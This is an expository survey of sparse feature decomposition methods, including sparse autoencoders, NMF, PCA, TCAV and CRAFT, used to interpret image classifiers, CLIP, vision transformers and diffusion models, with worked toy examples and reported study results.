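# Sparse feature decomposition in vision, diffusion and multimodal models

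## Features, dictionaries and the models they are taken from

Sparse feature decomposition is a technique for studying the numbers a neural network computes for an input. It rewrites them as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a large set that an algorithm has learned. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person can name, such as a parrot, a brick texture or a style of painting. They have used the technique most on language models, but they also apply it to networks that classify images, match them with text or generate them. There it might help people find out what a model has learned and remove what they do not want.

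An *activation* is the vector that one layer of a network computes for one image, one square of an image or one word. A *unit*, often called a neuron, is one coordinate of that vector. A *dictionary* is a learned set of directions whose weighted sums approximate activations. A *feature* is one entry of the dictionary, with a direction and a strength that depends on the input. This approach assumes that networks represent concepts as directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis.

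### Why single units are hard to read

The obvious way to interpret activations is to take one unit at a time and look at the images that activate it most. This works for some units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found families of units that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. They also found a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When they optimised an image to excite that unit, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the unit was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. A unit like this, which responds to several unrelated concepts, is called *polysemantic*, while a unit that responds to only one is *monosemantic*. Polysemantic units make computations hard to trace, because if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single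 weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with $m$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks use this extra room. They trained networks to compress five made-up concepts into two units and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

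These were toy models, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Polysemantic units also don't prove that a network uses superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two concepts lie on perpendicular directions, rotated 45 degrees from the units' axes. Both units respond to both concepts, but the concepts don't overlap and no information is lost. Whether concepts are in superposition depends on the angle between their directions, and in a trained network nobody knows those directions in advance.

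### Three concepts in two dimensions

Shi and colleagues also work through a case small enough to do by hand. Take a layer with two units and three concepts, here labelled parrot, snow and car. Give each concept a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

$$w_{\text{parrot}}=(1,\,0),\qquad w_{\text{snow}}=(-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad w_{\text{car}}=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The activation for an image is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength. Each concept is read back by taking the inner product of the activation with that concept's direction. The inner product of any two of these directions is −½, so each concept present changes the readings of the other two, an effect called *interference*. A ReLU then reduces this interference by replacing negative readings with zero.

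| Present, at strength 1 | Activation | Readings (parrot, snow, car) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| parrot | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| snow | (−0.5, 0.87) | −½, 1, −½ | 0, 1, 0 |
| parrot and snow | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept present, the readout recovers it exactly at any strength. With two, it finds the right concepts but halves their strengths. With three, the activation is the same as for an empty image, so no method could tell the two apart. Superposition causes fewer of these errors when concepts are rare. If each concept appears independently in half of all images, two or more appear together in half of them, compared with about 0.7% if each appears in 5% of images.

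The example has so far treated the three directions as known, but in a trained network an algorithm has to infer them from activations alone. The rarity of the concepts helps here too, because if they seldom coincide, nearly all activations lie on three rays from the origin. Many dictionaries could rebuild those points exactly. One made of the directions left, right, up and down rebuilds the snow activation with two features, left at 0.5 and up at 0.87, for a total strength of 1.37. A dictionary that contains the snow direction itself needs one feature at strength 1. A procedure that penalises the number of active features, or their total strength, will therefore favour the three true directions. The same penalty can also give misleading results. For example, if parrots only ever appeared in snow, the dictionary with the lowest penalty would hold a single "parrot in snow" feature.

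Sparse dictionary learning began with images. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field described patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, and penalized both reconstruction error and the spread of activity over many patterns. Their algorithm learned 192 patterns from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the patterns were small oriented edges, similar to what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Until then, signal processing had relied on fixed dictionaries such as wavelets, according to *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014). Learned dictionaries later spread to denoising and object recognition. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and, separately, Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to the activations of language models. A year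 later, Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied it to a vision model, the same image classifier in which Olah and colleagues had found polysemantic units.

### The sparse autoencoder

Other methods also produce dictionaries, among them k-means, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation, but most recent work uses the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). Olshausen and Field had to solve a small optimisation problem for every image patch to find its weights. An SAE replaces that search with one pass through a small network. For an activation $x$ with $d$ coordinates, the encoder computes $n$ feature strengths and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

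$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=b+W_{\text{dec}}\,z=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i\,d_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is its direction. The vectors $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. The ratio $n/d$ is the *expansion factor*. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, decomposed image vectors of 768 numbers with expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32, which gave them between 6,144 and 24,576 features. Training needs no labels and leaves the network under study unchanged. In the original recipe it minimises

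$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i}|z_i| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second, the *L1 penalty*, grows with total feature strength, as in the parrot example, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The SAE could shrink this penalty just by making every $z_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long, so implementations commonly fix the length of each $d_i$ at 1.

The L1 penalty has a side effect. Suppose a single feature accounts for an activation and its true strength is $t$. Minimising $(t-z)^2+\lambda z$ gives $z=t-\lambda/2$: the SAE underestimates every strength by the same amount and loses weak features altogether. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty. Their *TopK* encoder keeps the $K$ largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero,

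$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),$$

so that the reconstruction loss is the main thing left to minimise. The sparsity level $K$ becomes a number that the researcher picks, where previously it took trial and error with $\lambda$. On language models TopK also rebuilt activations better than the L1 version at equal sparsity.

With a fixed $K$, a patch of blank sky gets as many active features as a crowded street. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relax this rule by keeping the $B\times K$ largest strengths across a batch of $B$ activations, so that $K$ holds only on average. On language model activations, the number of active features then ranged from one to more than 80. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) found that in an image generator BatchTopK used more features for the centre of the picture than for its borders. After training, Bussmann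 and colleagues replace the batch rule with one threshold for all features, estimated by averaging the smallest strength kept in each of many batches. Otherwise, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the features of one input would depend on the other inputs in its batch.

The *Matryoshka* SAE addresses a different fault. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe what pressure for sparsity does to concepts that form a hierarchy. A large dictionary may break a general feature into narrow ones and keep no general one (*splitting*). Or the general feature may survive with holes in it, so that a feature for female names fires on every such name except "Lily", which has a feature of its own (*absorption*). Independent properties may also fuse, as when "red" and "triangle" become "red triangle".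 Their remedy is to order the features and to require the first few to rebuild the activation unaided, then the first few more, up to the full dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\|x-\Big(b+\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_i\,d_i\Big)\Big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ lists the nested sizes. Early features have to be broadly useful, because they cannot lean on later ones. On the language model Gemma-2-2B this cut a standard measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 and cost two percentage points of reconstruction quality, by the account of Shi and colleagues. Readers of the vision literature should watch the name. The Matryoshka SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues nests sparsity levels: it rebuilds each activation with the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on features of a single dictionary, and adds up the errors.

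All these variants can leave *dead features*, which never fire, or fire so rarely that training hardly changes them. Gao and colleagues, who count a feature as dead after 10 million words or word fragments without firing, found up to 90% dead in large dictionaries. They reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss, which trains the strongest dead features to predict the error the live ones leave. Zaigrajew and colleagues still found at least 5% of features dead with TopK on CLIP, an image-text model described below. On synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that dead features multiply at low sparsity levels in BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs, with or without the auxiliary loss.

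The usual score for reconstruction is $R^2$, or explained variance:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_x\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\sum_x\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one 1. On CLIP's image vectors, Zaigrajew and colleagues measured about 0.83 for a TopK SAE with $K=64$ and 0.99 with $K=256$. An L1 version reached 0.998, but only by keeping some 45% of its 6,144 features active, which is hardly sparse.

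A high $R^2$ is weak evidence that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give each possible activation its own feature and reconstruct all of them perfectly with $K=1$, without revealing any structure. A small reconstruction error can also considerably worsen the network's performance. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from their largest SAE, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

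### Steering

A dictionary also offers a handle for intervention. *Steering* means changing a feature's strength while the network runs, in order to change what comes out. To set feature $k$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, encode the activation, overwrite $z_k$, decode, and pass the result to the next layer:

$$x'=\hat{x}+(\alpha-z_k)\,d_k .$$

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this form, which loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Adding the error $x-\hat{x}$ back gives $x'=x+(\alpha-z_k)\,d_k$, which changes the activation only along $d_k$. In the toy example, setting snow to 1 in the activation for a lone parrot, (1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.87), the same activation as for a parrot in snow.

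Setting $\alpha=0$ removes a feature. Cywiński and Deja instead multiply the strengths of unwanted features by a negative number, which pushes the activation in the opposite direction from those features. Large positive or negative values of $\alpha$ can produce an *out-of-distribution activation*, one unlike any that the network computes in normal use. A change in the output may then result from disruption to the network's computation and have little to do with the concept.

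### The models

A **convolutional classifier** slides small filters across an image in successive layers, then assigns the image to one of a fixed list of categories. Each layer produces a grid of vectors, one for each image position, and researchers usually treat each vector as one activation. InceptionV1 is a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Gorton sampled ten positions from each training image, favouring those with large activations because most positions show plain background and produce small ones.

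The **vision transformer** cuts an image into squares and turns each into a vector, its *patch token*. A 336 × 336 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel squares yields 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. The network adds one more vector, the *CLS token*, to summarise the whole image. In each layer, attention lets every token take in information from the others, and a small network then processes each token separately. An SAE can work on the CLS token, where one activation covers the whole image, or on patch tokens, which also let researchers map where a feature appears in the image.

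**CLIP** is a *vision-language encoder*. It pairs an image encoder, often a vision transformer, with a text encoder, and both output vectors in the same space. Training on large numbers of captioned images pulls the vectors of each matching pair together and pushes mismatched ones apart, so a photograph of a parrot ends up close to the words "a photo of a parrot". This shared space, which plain classifiers lack, let Zaigrajew and colleagues name SAE features automatically by comparing the features' directions with CLIP's vectors for a list of words. SigLIP is a later model of the same type.

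A **multimodal language model** gives written answers to questions about pictures. In LLaVA, a widely studied example, CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into patch tokens, a learned projection converts these into the format of the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes them along with the user's question. A researcher can therefore steer a feature in the image encoder and see how the written answer changes without modifying the language model.

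A **diffusion model** generates images by removing noise. In training it sees pictures with random noise mixed in and learns to predict the noise. To generate, it starts from pure noise and takes away a part of its prediction at each of a series of *timesteps*, often around 50. In Stable Diffusion, the open model that most of this research uses, the predictor is a *U-Net*, a convolutional network that shrinks its grid of vectors in stages and enlarges it again. The prompt enters through *cross-attention* blocks, in which each grid position draws information from the vectors of the prompt's words. Many newer generators use a *diffusion transformer* instead, which cuts the noisy image into tokens as a vision transformer does. To follow the prompt more closely, most systems run the predictor twice per timestep, once with the prompt (the conditional pass) and once without it (the unconditional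 pass), and exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}+g\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}}-\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}),$$

where each $\epsilon$ is a noise prediction and $g$ is the guidance scale. One image thus yields a great many activations. The U-Net blocks that Cywiński and Deja studied each produce a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,280 coordinates, which over 50 timesteps comes to 12,800 activations per block from the conditional pass alone. They trained on that pass only, with a guidance scale of 9, but applied the finished SAE to both passes during generation. They also used one dictionary for all timesteps, whereas Kim and colleagues had earlier trained a separate one for each.

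## Finding concepts in image classifiers

An image classifier outputs a label but no reason for it. The first widely used tools for finding reasons were *attribution maps*, heatmaps of the pixels that most influence the output. These maps show where the evidence for a label is in the image, but not what that evidence is. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, give the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, labels "shovel". A heatmap marks part of the photograph but doesn't explain the mistake. When they decomposed the network's activations, they found two concepts behind the label: dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people wear to clear snow.

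In *concept discovery*, an algorithm takes a network's activations and returns a set of directions, without a predefined list of concepts. A person then works out what each direction stands for, usually from the images that activate it most.

Concept discovery grew out of a method that tests for concepts chosen in advance. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced *TCAV*, short for testing with concept activation vectors. An analyst who suspects that stripes matter to the class "zebra" collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and runs both sets through the network. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations at one layer, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v$, becomes the concept vector. Write $h(a)$ for the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from an activation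 $a$. The quantity

$$S(a)=\nabla h(a)\cdot v$$

is the rate at which that score rises as the activation moves towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S(a)$ is positive. Random pictures also produce a vector of some kind, so the analyst repeats the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discards the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

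Kim and colleagues also compared TCAV with attribution maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and made some of the captions wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, and the accuracy showed whether a network had relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who looked at attribution maps correctly identified which one the network had relied on 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

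TCAV needs few examples of a concept. Thirty pictures of arms were enough to show that arms matter to the class "dumbbell". But it can only test concepts that someone has already thought of, so it would probably have missed the ski pants in the astronaut example.

### Matching units to labels

One way round this is to test a very long list of concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, kept the network's own units as the directions and looked for a label for each. They merged several image collections into one, Broden, in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel, and added automatically generated colour labels. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image, marked the area $M$ above the threshold, and compared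 it with the labelled region $L$ for each of about 1,200 concepts:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum|M\cap L|}{\sum|M\cup L|},$$

where the sums run over images. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score passed 0.04. That is a low bar: if a unit's area and a labelled region each cover 100 pixels, they pass with an overlap of eight. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

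In their most important experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether individual units match concepts better than arbitrary directions do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer. A rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Units therefore line up with nameable concepts far more often than arbitrary directions do. The experiment doesn't show that every concept has a unit, and the method cannot detect concepts that are spread over several units or missing from Broden.

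### From clusters to matrix factorisation

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, dropped both the labels and the units. Their method, ACE, works on one class at a time:

1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch whole objects as well as parts and textures. This gives 7,250 segments.
2. Resize each segment, fill the space around it with grey, and record its activation in a late layer of the classifier.
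3. Group the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of 25 centres and moves the centres until they settle.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest each centre, and drop clusters that are too small or come from too few images.
5. Rank the remaining clusters by TCAV score, with the segments as the concept's examples.

Thirty people tried to spot the odd one out among six image segments, five of which came from the same cluster. They succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. The rankings also included concepts that few analysts would have tested. For the class "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images that Ghorbani and colleagues checked contained a jersey.

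ACE could assign each segment to only one concept, the grey filling around the segment could affect the activation, and there was no way to measure how much information was lost with the discarded segments. It also returned near-duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea.

Matrix factorisation avoids several of these problems because it describes an activation as a sum of concepts, from which a researcher can rebuild the activation. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, a method that does not use segments. ICE takes the grid of vectors that the last convolutional layer computes for each image of a class, stacks the vectors from all positions into one table, and factorises the table. The researcher can then feed the rebuilt activations to the rest of the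 network and measure how often its prediction stays the same.

Principal component analysis (PCA) did best on this test of fidelity, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) came close and k-means did worst. The order was different when Zhang and colleagues tested how well people could recognise the concepts. They showed 157 participants an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of examples it belonged to. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, participants chose correctly 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with k-means and 38% with PCA, compared with 20% by chance. NMF clearly beat PCA on all three networks in the study, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant on only one.

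CRAFT, the method of Fel, Picard and colleagues, also uses NMF. It starts from the images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. It takes random crops of these images, averages each crop's grid into one vector and factorises the vectors. If a concept is hard to name, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises them again at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet combined the concept's parts. This helped a little: non-experts found the odd one out in 67% of trials with the finer concepts and 61% with the originals, while the gain for experts was not significant. CRAFT also traces each concept's strength back to the pixels, which gives a heatmap of where the concept appears in the image.

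In a test of whether such explanations are useful, people studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new images. The score is their accuracy relative to that of people who saw no explanations. On a classifier of huskies and wolves with a hidden bias, CRAFT scored 1.53, ACE 1.15 and the best attribution map 1.34. On fossil leaves, CRAFT's lead was smaller, at 1.15 to 1.13. On two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, so people did worse with its explanations than with none, and no other method helped either.

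### One objective, four constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, pointed out that all these methods solve the same problem. Put the activations in a matrix $A$, one per row. Put the directions in a dictionary $D$, also one per row, and the strengths, or *codes*, in a matrix $Z$ with one row per activation. Leaving aside offsets, every method looks for

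$$\min_{Z,\,D}\ \|A-ZD\|_F^2 ,$$

where the norm adds up the squares of all the entries of the error. The methods differ only in what they allow $Z$ and $D$ to be. The sparse autoencoder fits the same scheme, with codes that come from its encoder.

A small NMF shows what the constraints do. Take three crops from photographs of police vans, and a layer with three units. The first crop shows a wheel, the second a police logo and the third both:

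$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The middle unit responds to wheels and logos alike, so it is polysemantic. The task is to rebuild $A$ from two directions without any negative numbers, and the zeros settle the answer. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so any direction that contributes to the wheel crop must have a zero in the third unit. Likewise, any direction that contributes to the logo crop must have a zero in the first. But the wheel crop needs a direction that is positive in the first unit, and the logo crop needs one that is positive in the third. Each crop therefore has one of the two directions to itself, and that direction must be a multiple of the crop:

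$$A=ZD=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the scale remains undetermined, because doubling a direction and halving its strengths leaves their product unchanged. Real activations rarely have an exact solution, so a solver alternates between improving $Z$ with $D$ fixed and improving $D$ with $Z$ fixed until the error stops falling. The result may be only a local optimum.

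PCA also reconstructs this $A$ exactly, but its directions are multiples of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The wheel crop is the first plus the second, the logo crop is the first minus the second, and the mixed crop is twice the first. Neither direction stands for a wheel or a logo. The second means something like "wheel rather than logo", which may be why people in the ICE study found PCA's concepts so hard to match. K-means with two clusters must assign the mixed crop to either the wheel or the logo cluster. Grouping it with the wheel crop gives a shared centre of (2, 1.5, 1), which describes neither crop well and leaves a squared error of 2.5.

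The same pattern appeared at full size when Fel, Boutin and colleagues ran the three older methods on the last layer of ResNet50 for ten ImageNet classes. They describe the sparsity figures as the share of non-zero strengths, but the k-means value makes sense only as the share of zeros, because k-means uses one concept at a time.

| Method | Codes $Z$ | Dictionary $D$ | Relative error | Zero strengths |
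|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | a single 1 in each row | unrestricted | 0.66 | 95% |
| PCA | unrestricted | perpendicular directions of length 1 | 0.54 | 0% |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | no negative entries | no negative entries | 0.57 | 44% |
| SAE | encoder output, at most $K$ active | usually length 1 | not in this test | set by $K$ |

PCA has the smallest error possible for a given number of directions, but it uses every direction for every activation. NMF is slightly less accurate, but nearly half the values in its codes are zero.

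NMF requires non-negative activations, which a ReLU guarantees but many vision transformers don't provide. ACE, ICE and CRAFT also build a separate dictionary for each class, so studying all of ImageNet takes a thousand factorisations. Standard solvers for NMF, PCA and k-means don't naturally learn from small batches of data, whereas an SAE trains in batches like any other neural network and can cover all classes with one dictionary. This is the main reason SAEs are now used for much of this work.

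Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs on up to 250 million tokens per epoch. On four large vision models, SAEs reconstructed activations better at equal sparsity than two variants of NMF that accept negative values, but their dictionaries changed more between training runs. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs had no advantage in reconstruction and sparsity over PCA or k-means with 16,384 clusters, but their features matched labelled concepts in the ADE20K image collection better. The choice of comparison methods may explain much of the disagreement about reconstruction, since Fel, Lubana and colleagues did not test PCA or k-means. If so, the case for SAEs on images depends more on scale and more recognisable features than on lower reconstruction error.

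Recent work also automates naming the concepts, which ACE and CRAFT left to people. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) trains an SAE on the output of an image encoder, uses a multimodal language model to describe each feature from its top images, and builds a classifier on the resulting concepts.

### How much a concept matters to a class

A direction can help to rebuild activations without affecting the predicted label. Grass appears in many photographs of St Bernards, so a dictionary will probably contain a direction for it, but the network may not use grass to recognise the dog. Concept discovery therefore needs a second step, which estimates each concept's *importance*. Fel, Boutin and colleagues describe this step as attribution with concepts in place of pixels. It changes a concept's strength, passes the rebuilt activation through the rest of the network, and measures the change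 in the class score.

The calculation is simplest at the last layer of a typical classifier, where the class score is a weighted sum of the units. If $w$ holds the weights for the class, concept $i$ contributes exactly $z_i\,(d_i\cdot w)$ to the score. Suppose the weights for "police van" in the example above are (1, 0, 0.5). The wheel direction contributes 2·1 + 1·0 + 0·0.5 = 2. The logo direction contributes 0·1 + 1·0 + 2·0.5 = 1. The mixed crop's score is the sum of the two, 3.

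ACE's measure, the TCAV score, looks only at the sign of the effect. Both directions raise the score for every image, so both get the maximum of 1, although the wheel matters twice as much. CRAFT instead uses the *total Sobol index*, a tool from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each strength by an independent random number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and records how the class score $y$ varies:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid m_{j},\ j\neq i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} .$$

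The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers stay fixed. For the mixed crop, $y=2m_1+m_2$. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the wheel contributes 4/12 of the total 5/12, which gives it an index of 0.8 and the logo an index of 0.2. In earlier layers, where concepts interact, each concept's index also includes its joint effects with other concepts, so the indices can sum to more than 1.

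A deletion test can check a ranking of concepts by importance by removing them in order, starting with the most important. The better the ranking, the faster the class score should fall. On more than 100,000 images, Fel, Picard and colleagues found that the score fell faster with Sobol rankings than with TCAV rankings. Concepts at the last layer can be ranked without sampling. Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that several simple measures, including setting one concept at a time to zero, give the best possible order there.

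A class-wide average can still hide how the network handles particular images. For the class "lemon", one study found that peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of images. Peel texture also explained why the network mistook an orange for a lemon. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

### The missing curve detectors of InceptionV1

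Most of these studies looked at late layers, where the concepts are objects and their parts. The early layers of InceptionV1 offer a stricter test of dictionary learning, because researchers already knew the units in those layers in unusual detail and could predict which features were missing.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten units in a layer called mixed3b. Each unit responds most to curves at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it. They checked this with natural photographs, and Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand for one unit. They also tested drawn curves of every orientation and many radii, some of which raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. When they plotted the ten units' responses around a circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom,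 where no unit specialised in those orientations. They suggested that "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations, help to fill the gaps.

Superposition could explain the missing orientations, since the network might represent them along directions that several units share. Gorton tested this idea with an SAE that had eight times as many features as there were units. It covered only the layer's branch with 5 × 5 filters, where earlier work had located the curve units. Gorton then tested the features on the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known units, and others responded to several of the missing orientations.

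The SAE also decomposed unit 359, a known double-curve unit. Its three strongest features were two single-curve detectors, one for each orientation, and a third that still responded to both. The third could have been a real concept or a failure of the SAE to separate the two curves. Gorton trained two more SAEs with heavier sparsity penalties, and the double-curve feature weakened as the penalty rose, while the single-curve features grew stronger. This suggests that the double-curve feature resulted from incomplete separation, but the test is not conclusive because a heavier penalty also changes which features an SAE tends to learn. Another unit, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

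Gorton calls the study a very early report and gives examples without counting how many features improve on units. Gorton had also assumed that each feature would sit within a single branch, but an SAE later trained on the whole layer found no feature that lay entirely in the 5 × 5 branch. The feature most concentrated there had only about 80% of its positive weight in that branch. Many features are probably spread across several branches, so a dictionary for one branch must miss part of what the layer represents. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examined how features are spread across branches and also reported examples of superposition across layers, but left mapping the whole network to future automated methods.

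## What sparse features in vision transformers respond to

Anyone who trains an SAE on a vision transformer has to choose which vectors to decompose. The network has many layers, and each layer holds both patch tokens and a CLS token. Some models also have *register tokens*, extra vectors that don't correspond to any image patch and carry information about the whole image. An SAE learns only features that help reconstruct its training vectors, so two dictionaries trained on different vectors from the same network can look quite different.

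### Tokens, layers and networks

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used CLS tokens alone. They trained an SAE on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels or captions. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, so they could check whether the classes that activate a feature form a natural group. For each feature they found the smallest WordNet category that contains all of those classes, and computed

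$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of classes that activate the feature}}{\text{number of ImageNet classes in that category}} .$$

A feature that responds to every kind of whale and nothing else scores 1. The measure is harsh, because if the feature also responds to one kind of warship, the smallest category containing everything it responds to becomes enormous and the score falls almost to zero. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to a long list of unrelated ones. At layer 36, 90 features each matched a group of several classes exactly, and these groups included whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays. Across all layers, only 479 of 491,520 features scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the network's 61,440 units.

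Patch tokens help show which part of an image a feature responds to. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE with 49,152 features, PatchSAE, on the CLS token and all 196 patch tokens from layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP encoder. In two pictures of hens in different settings, one feature fired on the hen in both, while others fired on yellow areas or netting in only one. Another feature responded to the printed word "MILK".

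To sort through the many features, Lim and colleagues computed each one's *label entropy*, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of the feature's total strength that comes from images of class $c$. The entropy is zero when all of that strength comes from one class. People could not interpret many of the features that fired rarely, weakly and across many classes. Among the features they could interpret, those with low entropy usually responded to a specific kind of object, and those with high entropy to a shared visual style.

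Most studies of this kind look at late layers, but Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, covered all depths of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. They annotated about 6,600 features by hand. In a separate blind comparison, they and 16 people from outside the field rated how easy features and single units were to interpret. Both groups rated the features as easier at every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features that respond to things like the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

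Early features respond to colours and lines, and their responses depend on how the image is divided into patches. One feature for L-shaped corners fired when the corner lay within a single patch, but not when the same corner was split between patches. By layer 5 of the label-trained network, a feature responded to the foreheads of many animals. Kim, Kim and colleagues also found curve features in an early layer. Together, the orientations these features prefer cover the full circle, much like the family Gorton had identified in InceptionV1. Other features respond to a position, such as one row or column of the grid, whatever the image shows there.

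What features respond to also depends on how the network was trained. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP with DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. Another CLIP feature responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoon crashes, and DINOv2 had no good match for it either.

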